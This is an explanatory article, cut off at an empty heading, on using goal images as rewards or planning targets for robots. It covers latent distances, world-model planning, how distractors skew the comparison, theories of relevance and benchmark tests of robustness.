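# Comparing a scene with a goal image while ignoring irrelevant details

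## How a goal image becomes a reward, and what it contains by accident

A goal image is a picture of how the world should look at the end of a task. Someone who wants a robot to set a table can give it a photograph of a set table instead of measuring coordinates or programming a test of success. *Rearrangement* (2020), which proposes putting an environment in order as a standard challenge for robots and simulated agents, lists goal images among several ways to state a task and describes their main attraction as the convenience of only having to take a picture.

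The photograph of the table also captures the afternoon light, the wallpaper, a book that someone left there and perhaps the robot's own arm. A distractor is anything visible in the scene or the goal image that is irrelevant to the task. An agent that measures its progress by comparing the scene with the photograph needs a way to ignore distractors.

### Policy input, reward and planning cost

Robots use goal images in three ways. The most direct is to feed the image to a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action based on the current observation. A policy that also takes a goal is called goal-conditioned, and it lets one network serve many tasks. *Accelerating Goal-Conditioned RL Algorithms and Research* (2024) writes such a policy as π(a | s, g), the probability of action a given observation s and goal g. For the robots discussed here, s and g are both images.

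Such a policy can learn without anyone writing down goals for it. In *Self-supervised Learning of Image Embedding for Continuous Control*, Florensa, Degrave and colleagues (2019) let simulated robots try to reach earlier camera views. They then relabelled about half of the recorded attempts, replacing the original goal with a frame from up to 32 steps later in the same recording. This turned an attempt that missed its original goal into a successful example of reaching a different one.

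A robot can't photograph the future, so much current work uses image-editing software to produce the goal image from the current camera view and a written instruction. Chatterjee, Shrirao and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Images Are Control Targets*, fed such images to two ready-made policies in CALVIN, a simulated manipulation benchmark, and scored each image on 15 qualities. Success depended almost entirely on whether the image showed the right object in the right final state (a rank correlation of about 0.9). Photorealism had a correlation of about zero, and unrequested changes to the scene misled the policies. Over chains of five tasks, one policy succeeded 30.9% of the time with images from an editor the team had trained to leave the rest of the scene unchanged, compared with 4.4% with images from Gemini 3 Pro Image. This gap doesn't isolate the harm from unrequested changes, because the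 team's editor had also trained on CALVIN scenes, and Gemini did better on a second benchmark.

A goal image can also be used to compute the reward in reinforcement learning, which is the number an agent learns to maximize by trial and error. The natural choice is to give a higher reward the more similar the current view is to the goal image.

Pixel-by-pixel difference, the obvious measure of similarity between two images, gives a learner almost no guidance. Florensa and colleagues tracked it as a simulated ball moved around a wall to the spot shown in a goal image. The difference fluctuated around the same level for about four seconds and dropped only when the ball had nearly arrived. Even then it never reached zero, because no two frames matched exactly.

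Most systems therefore compare embeddings. An encoder is a network that turns an image into a list of numbers, and that list is the image's embedding. With suitable training, similar situations get similar lists. The distance between the embedding of the current view and that of the goal image is the latent distance, and its negative can serve as the reward, as in Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018), *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*:

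r = −‖e(o) − e(g)‖

Here e is the encoder, o is the current view and g is the goal image. The reward rises towards zero as the embeddings of o and g get closer.

The remaining use needs no trained policy. The agent has a world model, a learned model that predicts future observations or embeddings from actions. A planner tries out actions in this model and searches for those that minimise the latent distance between the predicted result and the goal image.

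### One planning step

*DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) builds a world model on top of DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network that it leaves unchanged. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) trains a much smaller encoder together with the model that makes the predictions. Both learn from recordings of actions and camera frames, with no rewards, and both plan in the same way. In Push-T, a simulated task, a round pusher has to shove a T-shaped block into the pose shown in a goal image. On this task, a planning step with LeWorldModel's settings goes as follows.

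1. The encoder turns the current camera frame and the goal image into embeddings. In LeWorldModel each is a list of 192 numbers. DINO-WM's encoder divides the image into 196 patches and produces 384 numbers for each.
2. The planner draws 300 random action sequences, each five steps long. One step bundles five movements, so a sequence covers 25 movements.
3. The world model rolls out each sequence. It predicts the next embedding from the current embedding and the first action, then the one after that, and so on, without ever drawing a picture.
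4. The planner scores each sequence by C = ‖ẑ − z_g‖², the squared distance between the last predicted embedding, ẑ, and the goal's embedding, z_g.
5. It keeps the 30 sequences with the lowest cost, works out their average and spread, and draws 300 new sequences around them. After up to 30 such rounds the average sequence becomes the plan. This search procedure goes by the name of the cross-entropy method.
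6. The agent carries out the plan, takes a new camera frame and starts again from the top.

So a single plan can involve 9,000 candidate sequences. Maes and colleagues report that the search takes less than a second, up to 48 times faster than with DINO-WM.

The method works well in tidy simulations. Zhou and colleagues tested DINO-WM on 50 pairs of starting points and goals in Push-T, and it reached 90% of the goals. DreamerV3, an earlier world model which they trained on the same recordings, reached 30%. Replanning from fresh camera frames also helps. In a task where the agent has to find its way through a door in a wall, replanning raised success to 96%, from 74% with a single fixed plan.

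*Spoofing the Latent State* (Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues, 2026) notes that every control decision in LeWorldModel depends on just two passes through the encoder and one distance. If that distance measures the wrong thing, a better search will only find the wrong outcome more reliably.

### The mug scene

In a toy example, three numbers describe a table: the positions of a mug and a book, in centimetres along the edge, and the brightness of a lamp, from 0 to 5. A person puts the mug where she wants it and takes a photograph, which shows the state (40, 10, 5). She cares only about the mug, but the book and the lamp happened to be in the frame.

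Later, with the mug somewhere else, an agent receives the photograph as its goal. Compare two ways the attempt might end.

| State | Mug | Book | Lamp | Squared distance, everything | Squared distance, mug only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal photo | 40 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Outcome A | 40 | 30 | 0 | 0 + 400 + 25 = 425 | 0 |
| Outcome B | 25 | 10 | 5 | 225 + 0 + 0 = 225 | 225 |

Outcome A is a success because the mug is exactly where it should be, even though someone has moved the book and switched off the lamp. Outcome B is a failure because the mug is 15 centimetres off, although the book and lamp match the photo. The plain squared distance is 425 for A and 225 for B, so a planner that minimises it will choose B. It would still choose B if the mug were up to about 20 centimetres off.

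The result also depends on the choice of units. If the lamp is measured on a scale from 0 to 100, the distance for outcome A rises to 10,400, and nearly all of it comes from the lamp.

This is easy to fix when the state comes as three labelled numbers. We can multiply each squared difference by a weight before adding them up. With weights (1, 0, 0), outcome A scores 0 and outcome B scores 225, which is the right order.

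A photograph has no separate variable for the mug. A latent distance still gives some parts of a scene more weight than others, but those weights result from the encoder's training, and nobody chooses them. In DINO-WM, the cost adds up squared differences over 196 patches × 384 numbers per patch = 75,264 numbers, all counted equally. A mug that covers four patches supplies about 2% of those terms, while wallpaper that fills most of the image supplies far more. These shares are only a rough guide to influence, since the numbers for one patch also reflect its surroundings.

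Toso, Shadunts and colleagues (2026), in *JEPA-Bisim*, found that DINO-WM's planning gets worse when the background changes or distractors appear at test time, even though actions have the same effects as before. General-purpose vision networks represent backgrounds as well as objects. They argue that training an encoder specifically for prediction would not necessarily fix this, because scenery that hardly changes between frames is the easiest thing to predict, so an encoder can lower its training error by encoding it.

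Sometimes the accidental weights suit the task, as when the goal is to position a block. Bhosikar and colleagues took 4,000 Push-T scenes, redrew each with one thing altered, and measured how far LeWorldModel's embedding moved. Shifting the block by one pixel moved it about three times as far as shifting the pusher by one pixel. Copying the block's pose from one scene into another reproduced 99% of the squared embedding distance between the two scenes, while copying the pusher's position reproduced 44%. (The shares overlap, so they do not add up to 100%.) But only the block and the pusher move in Push-T, so it is about as easy a case as possible. The embedding distance also levels off quickly. A shift of 32 pixels already moves the embedding 88% as far as swapping in an unrelated scene, so the distance is a poor measure of how far away a distant block is.

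### One picture, several intentions

Only part of this problem is a fault in the encoder. Even an encoder that recovered the mug, the book and the lamp without error would leave the mug scene unsolved, because the photograph does not determine what the person wants.

She might want the mug at 40. She might want the lamp on, in which case the right weights are (0, 0, 1) and outcome B succeeds. Or she might want the mug 30 centimetres to the right of the book. That gap is 10 centimetres in outcome A and 15 in outcome B, so both fail, but B comes closer. The same photograph fits all three wishes, but they rank the outcomes differently.

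Published benchmarks have this ambiguity too. In the Push-T task of Zhou and colleagues, both the block and the pusher have to end up where the goal image shows them. Bhosikar and colleagues describe success on Push-T as depending only on the block's pose, which makes the pusher in the goal image a distractor.

An agent that tries to match everything in effect pursues all the possible intentions at once. At best it wastes effort by moving the book after it has put the mug in place. At worst it undoes its own work. Suppose the agent has reached outcome A, then knocks the mug from 40 to 30 while sliding the book back to 10. The new state is (30, 10, 0), and the squared distance has fallen from 425 to 125. This is a large improvement by the agent's measure, even though the agent has undone the only thing the person asked for.

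Goal photographs can also leave out information. *Rearrangement* notes that an object out of view in the goal image could be in any number of hidden places, and that a picture is a poor way to ask for one thing to be inside another. Better weights cannot supply information that the photograph doesn't contain.

Nasiriany, Pong and colleagues (2021), in *DisCo RL*, offer a more general way to write down what a person wants. Their example is a robot that packs items into a box: what matters is where the items are relative to the box, wherever the box happens to be, and no single goal state can express that. They replace the goal state with a probability distribution over states and reward the agent for reaching likely ones. For a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, leaving out constants, the reward is

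r(s) = −½ (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)

where μ is the desired state and the matrix Σ⁻¹ holds the weights. Put 1, 0, 0 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the reward is minus half the mug-only distance: 0 for outcome A and −112.5 for outcome B. A zero weight means that every position of the book is equally acceptable. Entries off the diagonal tie quantities together, so the same formula can also express the wish for a fixed gap between mug and book.

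Someone still has to set the entries of the matrix. Nasiriany and colleagues observe that researchers have often chosen by hand which quantities to leave out of the goal, which takes effort and insight into the task and becomes very difficult with images.

More examples of success can narrow the possibilities. Xie, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning*, treated a goal image as one example of success and gave their system five. The system used these examples, along with practice on many earlier tasks, to learn a classifier that estimates whether a new view counts as success. For tasks about arranging two objects, the practice pictures showed the robot's arm in random poses and, in about a third of cases, stray objects, so that the classifier could learn to ignore both.

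In a simulated 3D navigation test with 45 trials, an agent found the right object 77.8% of the time when rewarded by the classifier, 33.0% when rewarded by pixel distance, and 44.0% when rewarded by latent distance from an encoder trained to reconstruct images. The two distances did worse even though they could use whichever of the five pictures was nearest. The classifier's margin over pixel distance probably depends on how cluttered the scenes are. In a rope-shaping task with clean simulated images and a fixed background, Xie and colleagues found pixel distance a reasonably good measure, slightly better than latent distance but still well behind the classifier. On a real robot arm, the classifier again did better than either distance, and its most common failures came when there were objects on the table that it had never seen.

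## Deciding which details the comparison should ignore

Setting the weights to (1, 0, 0) made the comparison in the mug scene correct. Choosing an encoder for photographs sets such weights indirectly, so a designer first has to know which details the encoder may discard.

*Dual Goal Representations* (Park, Mann and Levine, 2025) sets two requirements for a goal representation, the form in which a policy or planner receives the goal. It should be sufficient, meaning that an agent given only the representation can act as well as one given the goal itself. It should also be noise-invariant, meaning that details with no effect on reaching the goal do not change the representation.

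Sufficiency and invariance are each easy to achieve alone. The raw photograph is sufficient because it keeps all the information. An encoder that returns the same number for every photograph is invariant, but it is useless because it cannot distinguish one scene from another.

How much an encoder has to keep depends on the tasks it will serve. Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, therefore define sufficiency relative to a set of reward functions. Write φ(s) for the representation of state s, and π*_r for the best policy under reward function r. Then φ is sufficient for the set if, for every r in it,

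φ(s₁) = φ(s₂) implies π*_r(a | s₁) = π*_r(a | s₂)

Two states may share a representation only if the best action is the same in both for every task in the set. A self-driving car's representation fails this test if it omits the colour of the stoplight. Rakelly and colleagues also give a stricter definition, which also requires the long-run value of every action to match. They need it because a representation can be detailed enough to express the best policy but too coarse for an agent to learn it by trial and error.

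An encoder can drop less information when it has to serve more tasks. If the only task is to bring the mug to 40, the encoder can ignore the book and the lamp. If the agent has to match any possible photograph of the table, the encoder must keep all three numbers, because each one matters for some task. Rakelly and colleagues prove that one common kind of training, when it works perfectly, produces an embedding that is sufficient for every reward function. It trains the encoder so that the current embedding and the action carry as much information as possible about the next embedding. The drawback is that the embedding keeps everything predictable, including a video that loops on the wall.

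### A hidden state and pictures of it

Theorists pin down what counts as noise with a model called a block Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is a world in which the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. In the block version the agent never sees the state, only a picture of it. As Misra, Saran and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Principled Representation Learning from Videos for Reinforcement Learning*, set it out, the main parts are:

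- a set of hidden states s, such as the possible positions of the mug;
- a transition rule T(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a leads from s to s′;
- an emission rule q(x | s), the probability that state s produces image x;
- a reward that depends only on the hidden state and the action.

Each state has its own block of images, and no image belongs to two blocks, so a perfect decoder from images to states exists, although the agent has to learn it. Camera grain fits this model well because it changes at random from frame to frame, and one mug position can produce thousands of slightly different images. Under this model, noise invariance means that two goal images from the same block should get the same representation. Park and colleagues prove that describing a goal by how long it takes to reach meets both of their requirements. The model fails when a book hides the mug, because the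 same image could then come from many mug positions.

A wall video differs from camera grain because each frame follows from the last. Efroni, Misra and colleagues (2021), in *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics*, extended the model to cover noise of this kind. In their exogenous block Markov decision process the hidden state has two parts, s and ξ, which change separately:

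T(s′, ξ′ | s, ξ, a) = T(s′ | s, a) · T_ξ(ξ′ | ξ)

The action appears only in the first factor. In the paper's example, an agent walks past a pond. Its position on the path is s, while the ducks, swaying trees and changing light make up ξ, and the camera records both. If a mug has 100 possible positions in front of a video with 1,000 frames, there are 100,000 combinations. An agent that doesn't separate s from ξ, and so treats each combination as a new situation, has a thousand times more to explore than it needs.

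The formula also rules out any influence of ξ on s. This is a stronger condition than being exogenous, which only means evolving independently of the agent's actions. Rain, for example, is exogenous but can still prevent the agent from mowing the lawn.

### Controllable or not, relevant or not

Whether the agent can affect something and whether the task depends on it are separate matters. Wang, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Denoised MDPs*, cross the two to get four kinds of information. They imagine someone opening a curtain to let in sunlight. The curtain is controllable and relevant. A bird that the curtain scares away is controllable, in the sense that the action affects it, but irrelevant. The weather is relevant but uncontrollable, and a distant plane is neither. The same division applies to robots and cars:

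| | Relevant | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| Controllable | The mug a robot has to put in place | A book the robot could move but need not |
| Uncontrollable | A traffic light that decides when a car may go | A video playing on a wall |

Researchers disagree about whether to ignore features that affect reward but that the agent can't control, such as a traffic light. Wang and colleagues leave out such a feature if it evolves entirely on its own and only adds to or subtracts from the reward, because its contribution is then the same for every plan. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning World Models with Identifiable Factorization*, reply that an agent needs every feature that affects reward, controllable or not, and that real features are seldom so independent. For instance, a driver doesn't control the surrounding cars, but they react when she cuts in.

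On either view, the comparison has to include the traffic light. Suppose driving on green earns 1 point, driving on red loses 10 and waiting earns 0. When the light turns from green to red, the value of driving relative to waiting falls from +1 to −10, so the light does more than add the same constant to both values. Wang and colleagues themselves cite traffic lights as something a driver can't ignore. Pendharkar (2026) found in *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* that encoders trained without rewards can easily lose such features.

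*Learning Compact Models for Planning with Exogenous Processes* (Chitnis and Lozano-Pérez, 2019) proves that a planner loses nothing by ignoring uncontrollable variables if they don't affect the reward, don't affect the part of the world that the agent controls, and evolve independently of the uncontrollable variables that the planner keeps. A pedestrian signal with a countdown fails the last condition because it helps predict the traffic light. Relevance also depends on the task. A household robot can ignore the weather while doing laundry but not while mowing the lawn.

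A feature can also matter in the current view but not in the goal image. For example, a goal image of a car parked beyond a junction may happen to show a green light. The car has to obey the light on the way, but the light needn't be green when it arrives. In *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026) describe a similar asymmetry with a door that is randomly locked or open. The same actions bring the agent to the door in both cases, so the two states are interchangeable as goals, but the agent can do much more from the open one. The usual latent distance uses a single encoder for the current view and the goal image, so it has to keep the light in both or drop it from both.

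### Why dynamics cannot rule out the book

A learner can work out from recordings of camera frames and actions that the wall video is noise, because the video continues the same way whatever the robot does, and the mug responds to a push the same way whichever frame is showing. Liu and colleagues give a statistical test for the first fact. A variable is directly controllable if it still depends on the robot's last action once we know the whole previous state.

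By this test the book belongs with the mug, because it moves when the robot pushes it. *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* (Lamb, Islam and colleagues, 2022) describes a method meant to recover everything that a robot can control or that affects its control, explicitly including objects on the table that the arm can manipulate. Park and colleagues likewise treat the true poses of the arm and the objects as the hidden state in image-based robot control. So two goal photographs that differ only in the position of the book show different hidden states, and noise invariance in the block model gives no reason to treat them alike.

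Two people can supply the same goal photograph and want different things. One may care only about the mug and the other only about the book. These requests can't be distinguished from recordings, because the objects move the same way whoever is asking, so a better analysis of the dynamics would not help. A method that uses only the recordings and the photograph must treat both requests identically, and can't ignore the book for one person and the mug for the other. Information about which details matter has to come from a person, a reward or an assumption.

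This argument is an inference from the definitions, and neither Efroni and colleagues nor Lamb and colleagues state it as a theorem. It applies only to recordings that contain no evidence of what anyone wants. If the recordings show people carrying mugs to the table and leaving books alone, a learner could guess that the mugs matter more, but only by assuming that people move the things they care about.

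The mug scene shows how little the dynamics contribute. Suppose the robot can push the mug and the book, while the lamp runs on a timer. As before, in outcome A the mug is in the right place, and in outcome B it is 15 centimetres off.

| What the comparison counts | Weights (mug, book, lamp) | Squared distance, A | Squared distance, B | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | (1, 1, 1) | 425 | 225 | B |
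| What the robot can affect | (1, 1, 0) | 400 | 225 | B |
| What the person asked for | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 225 | A |

A perfect analysis of the dynamics removes the lamp from the comparison. This reduces the distance for outcome A by 25, but the planner still makes the wrong choice. If the robot could reach the lamp's switch, the analysis would keep the lamp and even that small gain would disappear. If the person cared about the gap between the two objects, the comparison would have to include the book, even though both objects would move as before.

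Pendharkar tested a case like the book at toy scale, using images of 12 × 12 pixels. The agent's actions switched a patch in one corner between two values, but the reward did not depend on the patch. An encoder trained partly to predict rewards dropped the patch. A simple classifier could recover the patch's value from the embedding only about half the time, no better than guessing. An encoder trained partly to predict actions kept the patch in one run out of three, and did no better when the reward depended on the patch. Three runs are weak evidence, but the pattern fits the argument.

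A method's success against other distractors is weak evidence that it can ignore the book. *CF-JEPA* (Byrd, Wright and Ha, 2026) modified LeWorldModel to plan with only the controllable part of the embedding. With two coloured rectangles sliding along the edges of the image, the modified version succeeded in 87% of Push-T trials, compared with 1% for LeWorldModel. No action could move those rectangles, so they were the same kind of distractor as the wall video.

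### Where relevance can come from

Irrelevant details are even harder to identify in video without recorded actions. If a robot arm is filmed in front of a video playing on a wall, both move in regular ways, and nothing in the film shows that only the arm responds to commands. Misra and colleagues prove that two common ways of learning from video, predicting later frames and judging whether one frame follows another, can work despite noise that varies independently from frame to frame. When the noise evolves over time, learning from video can require exponentially more data than learning from recordings with actions.

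Actions help identify irrelevant details only if whoever chose the actions ignored those details. Bastankhah and colleagues note that existing guarantees depend on this condition. If an operator stops a robot arm whenever somebody walks past, the passer-by's presence helps predict the action, so training an encoder to predict actions encourages it to keep information about the passer-by.

A reward can identify the book as irrelevant if it comes from a source other than the goal image. The latent distance cannot serve as this reward because it already contains the weights we are trying to set. The reward must also vary between states. Efroni and colleagues point out that if every state earns the same reward, a method that groups states by their rewards and consequences will merge them all.

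*CausalDreamer*, by Jha, Lukas and colleagues (2026), uses both actions and rewards. It re-encodes the output of a pretrained video model as four groups of numbers, one for each cell of the four-way division. Only the two controllable groups receive the action, and a reward predictor uses only the two relevant groups. On a scale where random actions score 0 and an expert scores 1, the system raised the average score from 0.175 to 0.199 on ten familiar tasks, and from 0.246 to 0.307 on six variants with a different background, object or maze. The gains are modest and required recordings with reward labels, which someone with only a photograph doesn't have. The system also plans by predicted reward, without a goal image.

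The remaining option is for the person to list the objects that matter. This specifies directly what is relevant, but mistakes in the list carry over to the comparison.

| Source of relevance | What it can remove | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Timing in video | Noise that is random in every frame | Distractors have no regular motion of their own |
| Several cameras | Whatever differs between simultaneous views, such as the camera angle | Every view shows everything the task needs |
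| Recorded actions | Things that evolve on their own, such as the wall video | Distractors affect neither the choice of actions nor the things the robot controls |
| Rewards | Anything the reward does not depend on, including the book | Someone has supplied rewards that reflect this task |
| Named objects | Everything that is not on the list | The list is complete, and software can find each object in both images |

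## Testing whether irrelevant details sway the comparison

A comparison needs to be tested to check that it ignores irrelevant details, however relevance was determined. The basic test is to change one irrelevant detail, keep everything the task depends on fixed, and record how much the distance or the robot's behaviour changes.

To judge the size of that change, we compare it with the effect of a real error. In the mug scene, the 20-centimetre book shift added 400 to the plain squared distance and the 15-centimetre mug error added 225. The ratio is 400 ÷ 225 ≈ 1.8, so the plain squared distance penalises a harmless book shift almost twice as heavily as a failed attempt. With the correct weights, the ratio would be 0.

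The ratio also depends on how far each object moves. Moving the book 5 centimetres would give 25 ÷ 225 ≈ 0.1, which looks reassuring even though the weights are just as wrong. A sensible test uses the smallest task error that counts as failure and the largest distractor change the robot is likely to meet.

### Where to put the distractor

A distractor can differ between the two images, appear identically in both, or move while the robot works. These placements test different things.

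| Placement | Example in the mug scene | Added to the squared distance | What the test can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same in both images | The book is at 30 in the photo and on the table | 0 | Whether an unfamiliar sight confuses the encoder |
| Current scene only | Someone slides the book from 10 to 30 after the photo | 400 | Whether the distractor upsets the comparison or a world model's predictions |
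| Goal image only | The photo shows the book at 30, but it is at 10 on the table | 400 | Whether the distractor upsets the comparison alone |
| Moving | The lamp flickers between 0 and 5, and the photo shows 5 | 0 to 25, changing all the time | Whether the distance changes when nothing relevant does |

Changing the scene and changing the goal photo add the same amount here, but they can affect a real planner differently. A strange object in either one can spoil the comparison, and one on the table can also spoil the predictions, because a world model predicts only from the current view.

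A background is easiest to handle when it is the same in both images. It contributes a weight multiplied by a squared difference, and that difference is zero, so even a comparison that gave the wallpaper a thousand times the weight of the mug would pass the test. If the goal photo came from another kitchen, the difference would no longer be zero, and the wallpaper could dominate the result.

Standard benchmarks often use this easy arrangement. According to Bhosikar and colleagues, the published test of LeWorldModel takes its goal image from 25 steps after the starting view in the same recorded episode. The two images share their background, lighting and camera angle, so a high score is weak evidence that the model can handle a goal photo taken elsewhere.

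In theory, a mismatch that no action can change doesn't affect which plan the planner picks. If the lamp stays off throughout, it adds 25 to every plan's score, so the ranking stays the same. But such a mismatch can weaken a reward based on distance. Suppose the mug is 15 centimetres from its place in the photo and the book is 20 centimetres from its own. The distance is √(225 + 400) = 25. If the book stays where it is, moving the mug into place lowers the distance only to 20, an improvement of 5 instead of the 15 it would be if the book already matched the photo. A robot told to stop once the distance drops below 10 would never stop.

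This reasoning assumes that the mug and the lamp make separate contributions, as they do in the toy scene. In a real embedding, the same numbers can depend on both an object and its background, so a new background may change how the encoder represents the object. That could explain why planners succeed less often even when the changed background stays still, as Toso and colleagues found with DINO-WM.

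Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) used *stable-worldmodel*, a platform for testing world models, to change one visual property of Push-T at a time. A new canvas colour cut LeWorldModel's success rate from 50.8% to 6%, and a new pusher colour cut it to 12%. DINO-WM's success rate fell less with the new canvas colour, from 20% to 10%, but it started much lower. The team also found that a world model's prediction error was a poor guide to whether its plans succeeded, so measuring prediction error can't replace testing the plans.

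### Distractors that move

One can test whether moving distractors affect the embedding by recording every combination of relevant and irrelevant motion. Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Visual Dynamics for World Model Planning*, paired each of four agent paths with each of four paths for the surrounding objects and rendered all 16 pairings in the same scene. Comparing videos that differ only in the agent's path, or only in the objects' paths, shows how much each kind of motion changes the embedding.

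They then divided the variation caused by the other objects by the variation caused by the agent. For LeWorldModel the ratio was 0.38 in MiniGrid, a simple grid world, and 0.49 and 0.09 in two driving simulators. An added layer trained to keep only the agent's part reduced the MiniGrid ratio to 0.02.

A low ratio is useful evidence, but it can mislead. With a different encoder on MiniGrid, one training change made the embedding respond more to the other objects, yet the ratio fell slightly because the response to the agent grew proportionally more. The ratio also counts all outside motion as interference, including the motion of cars a driver has to avoid.

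Moving distractors hurt planning too. In *World Models with Configurable Perception* (2026), existing world models kept an average of 42.0% of the success they had without distractors when distraction was at its highest level across three simulated tasks. A model that used a description of the task to select what to represent kept 83.8%. Training the existing models with the same level of distraction did not reliably restore their performance.

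### What the Distracting Control Suite tests

*The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known benchmark for visual distractors, though it has no goal images. It modifies six simulated control tasks, such as making a figure walk or swinging up a pole, by changing the camera position, changing the object colours, and using a video as the background. Each distraction can stay fixed during an attempt or change continuously, and its strength is adjustable. The physics and rewards stay the same.

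Agents trained without distractions coped best with new colours and worst with new backgrounds. Blending in an unfamiliar background at less than 10% strength halved the best methods' scores. Moving backgrounds hurt these agents about as much as still ones.

Testing one distraction at a time understated how much distractions hurt when combined. In one medium-difficulty setting with moving distractions, an agent kept 52% of its score with camera changes, 91% with colour changes and 83% with video backgrounds. If the effects multiplied, it would keep 0.52 × 0.91 × 0.83 ≈ 39% with all three, but it kept only 13%. Stone and colleagues also ran a blind version, with the camera turned away from the scene, and found that agents facing all three moving distractions scored barely higher than the blind version. A blind run is easy to add to any test and shows how much of a score needs no vision.

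Scores have since risen a lot. In *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026) report an average of 701 for their method, compared with 277 for DreamerV3 and 343 for the best method in the 2021 paper. The best 2021 average without distractions was 836.

A high score on this suite doesn't show that an agent could compare a scene with a goal image. The agents learn from a reward computed from the true state, so a policy can learn to ignore background information that remains in its embedding. A distance computed directly between embeddings has no later learning step to filter out that information, so background differences can change the result.

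In another experiment, Freed and colleagues trained agents to control a simulated robot arm in front of 88 real indoor scenes. For each camera frame, they then looked up the five frames from other episodes with the nearest embeddings. When the task was to lift a cube, 41% of DreamerV3's nearest frames showed the same room, compared with 8% for their own method. An encoder that ignored the room would score about 1%. Yet DreamerV3 lifted the cube at least as well, averaging 607 points against 562, though the difference was not statistically significant. Its embedding worked well for a policy trained on rewards, but as a measure of distance to a goal photo, it would tend to rate frames with the right room as closer than frames with the right arm position.

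This nearest-neighbour lookup requires only frames in which the task state and the background vary separately, not a planner or a robot.

### A photograph against a sketch

The clearest comparison on a real robot comes from *RT-Sketch* (Sundaresan, Vuong and colleagues, 2024). Its two policies have the same architecture, but one takes a photograph as its goal and the other takes a line drawing. Both were adapted from RT-1, an earlier policy that follows written instructions, and learned from about 80,000 recordings of people operating a robot remotely.

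The last frame of each recording served as its goal. The photo policy received that frame unchanged. For the sketch policy, a separate network turned the frame into a drawing. This network was trained on 500 sketches that the team had made of robot scenes and on a larger public collection of drawings.

In the distractor test, the robot had to move one object near another on a kitchen counter. The team had already recorded the goal photos and had sketches drawn from them. For each of 15 trials, they arranged the counter to match the recorded starting view, then added 5 to 9 distractor objects. They measured the distance in pixels between the moved object's final position and its position in the goal photo, and noted whether the robot grasped and placed objects excessively.

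| | Photo goal | Sketch goal |
|---|---|---|
| Position error, no added objects | 3.89 pixels | 3.49 pixels |
| Position error, 5 to 9 added objects | 7.95 pixels | 4.78 pixels |
| Excessive retrying, no added objects | 33% of runs | 6% of runs |
| Excessive retrying, 5 to 9 added objects | 67% of runs | 13% of runs |

On an uncluttered counter, the two policies were about equally precise. The added objects roughly doubled the photo policy's error and raised the sketch policy's by about a third. With distractors present, people who watched videos of the runs also rated the sketch policy 1.63 times as high for putting objects in the right place and 1.5 times as high for doing the right task.

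The photo policy often picked up the wrong object, put it down and picked it up again. In one trial it took a blue drink can instead of a blue bag of crisps. Retrying could also knock things off the counter or undo finished work, much like the agent in the mug scene that displaces the mug while tidying the book. The photo policy did this in a third of runs even without added objects. Sundaresan and colleagues attribute this to the policy trying to match every detail of the photo.

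The sketch policy's advantage probably comes from what each policy learned in training, because neither the sketch nor the photo showed the clutter. The team took the photo before the extra objects were added. Variety in the training images may have helped. The sketch policy trained on a random mixture of plain drawings, coloured drawings, edge outlines and unaltered photos, while the photo policy trained only on photos. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of this variety from the benefit of sketches as such.

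The distractors also never appeared in the goal image, where a sketch should help most because the person can leave them out. RT-1 is an old policy, and a larger one with broader training might handle clutter better. The sketches also have to be drawn with some care, and most were tracings over a camera image. In a test with five trials per type of drawing, freehand sketches had an error of 7.21 pixels on the same task without distractors, about twice that of tracings.

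### Which details to vary

A tester can't try every possible distractor, and how much a distractor changes the image is a poor guide to whether it does harm. Srivastava, Sathish and Rao (2026), in *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content*, trained eight kinds of agent to find an object, such as a bed, in simulated houses. They then changed one aspect of each house's appearance while keeping the floor plan, the positions of the objects and the starting points the same. The agents were given a type of object to find rather than a goal image, so the test changed only the current scene.

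New materials on the walls, floors and ceilings lowered average success the most, from 94% to 66%. New lighting left it at 92%, and a few extra small objects made no difference.

PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method whose vision was trained from scratch here, had a different weakness. It fell from 94% to 58% when a different model of the same type of object replaced the goal object. This replacement shifted the image's overall colour distribution by only about one step on a scale of 0 to 255, whereas new lighting shifted it by about five steps and left PPO at 95%. So a test should include changes to the look of the task object, even if they affect few pixels.

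The effect of combined changes was again hard to predict from the effects of single ones, so combinations have to be tested directly. For PPO, the losses from five separate changes added up to 94 percentage points, but the loss from all five together was 64. For TD-MPC2, an agent that plans with a world model, the separate losses added up to 34 points, and the loss from the combination was 45.

The effect of new surfaces also varied between houses, lowering average success from 96% to 87% in one and from 90% to 32% in another. Srivastava and colleagues point out that each agent trained in a single house with the goal in a fixed place, so it may have used the wall patterns as landmarks. Some of the drop may therefore come from removing useful information. Clutter that was harmless here may still hinder a robot arm, because objects on a shelf don't get in the way of an agent that only has to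 walk to the bed.

### Small changes to the goal image

Changes that a person can't see may still distort a comparison. Bhosikar and colleagues made deliberately chosen changes to the goal image in Push-T, altering no pixel by more than 4 on a scale of 0 to 255. They left the planner, the world model and the camera view unchanged. LeWorldModel's success rate over 300 episodes fell from 87% to 32% because the planner aimed for a wrong block pose. Random noise twice as large as these changes had almost no effect.

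Even a comparison that gives the right object most of the weight, as LeWorldModel's does in Push-T, can misjudge where that object is.

The result describes a worst case, and ordinary dust or a change of lighting is unlikely to do the same harm. But the result does show that adding random noise to goal images, though an easy test, can't establish that the comparison is safe from deliberate tampering.

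### How many trials a claim needs

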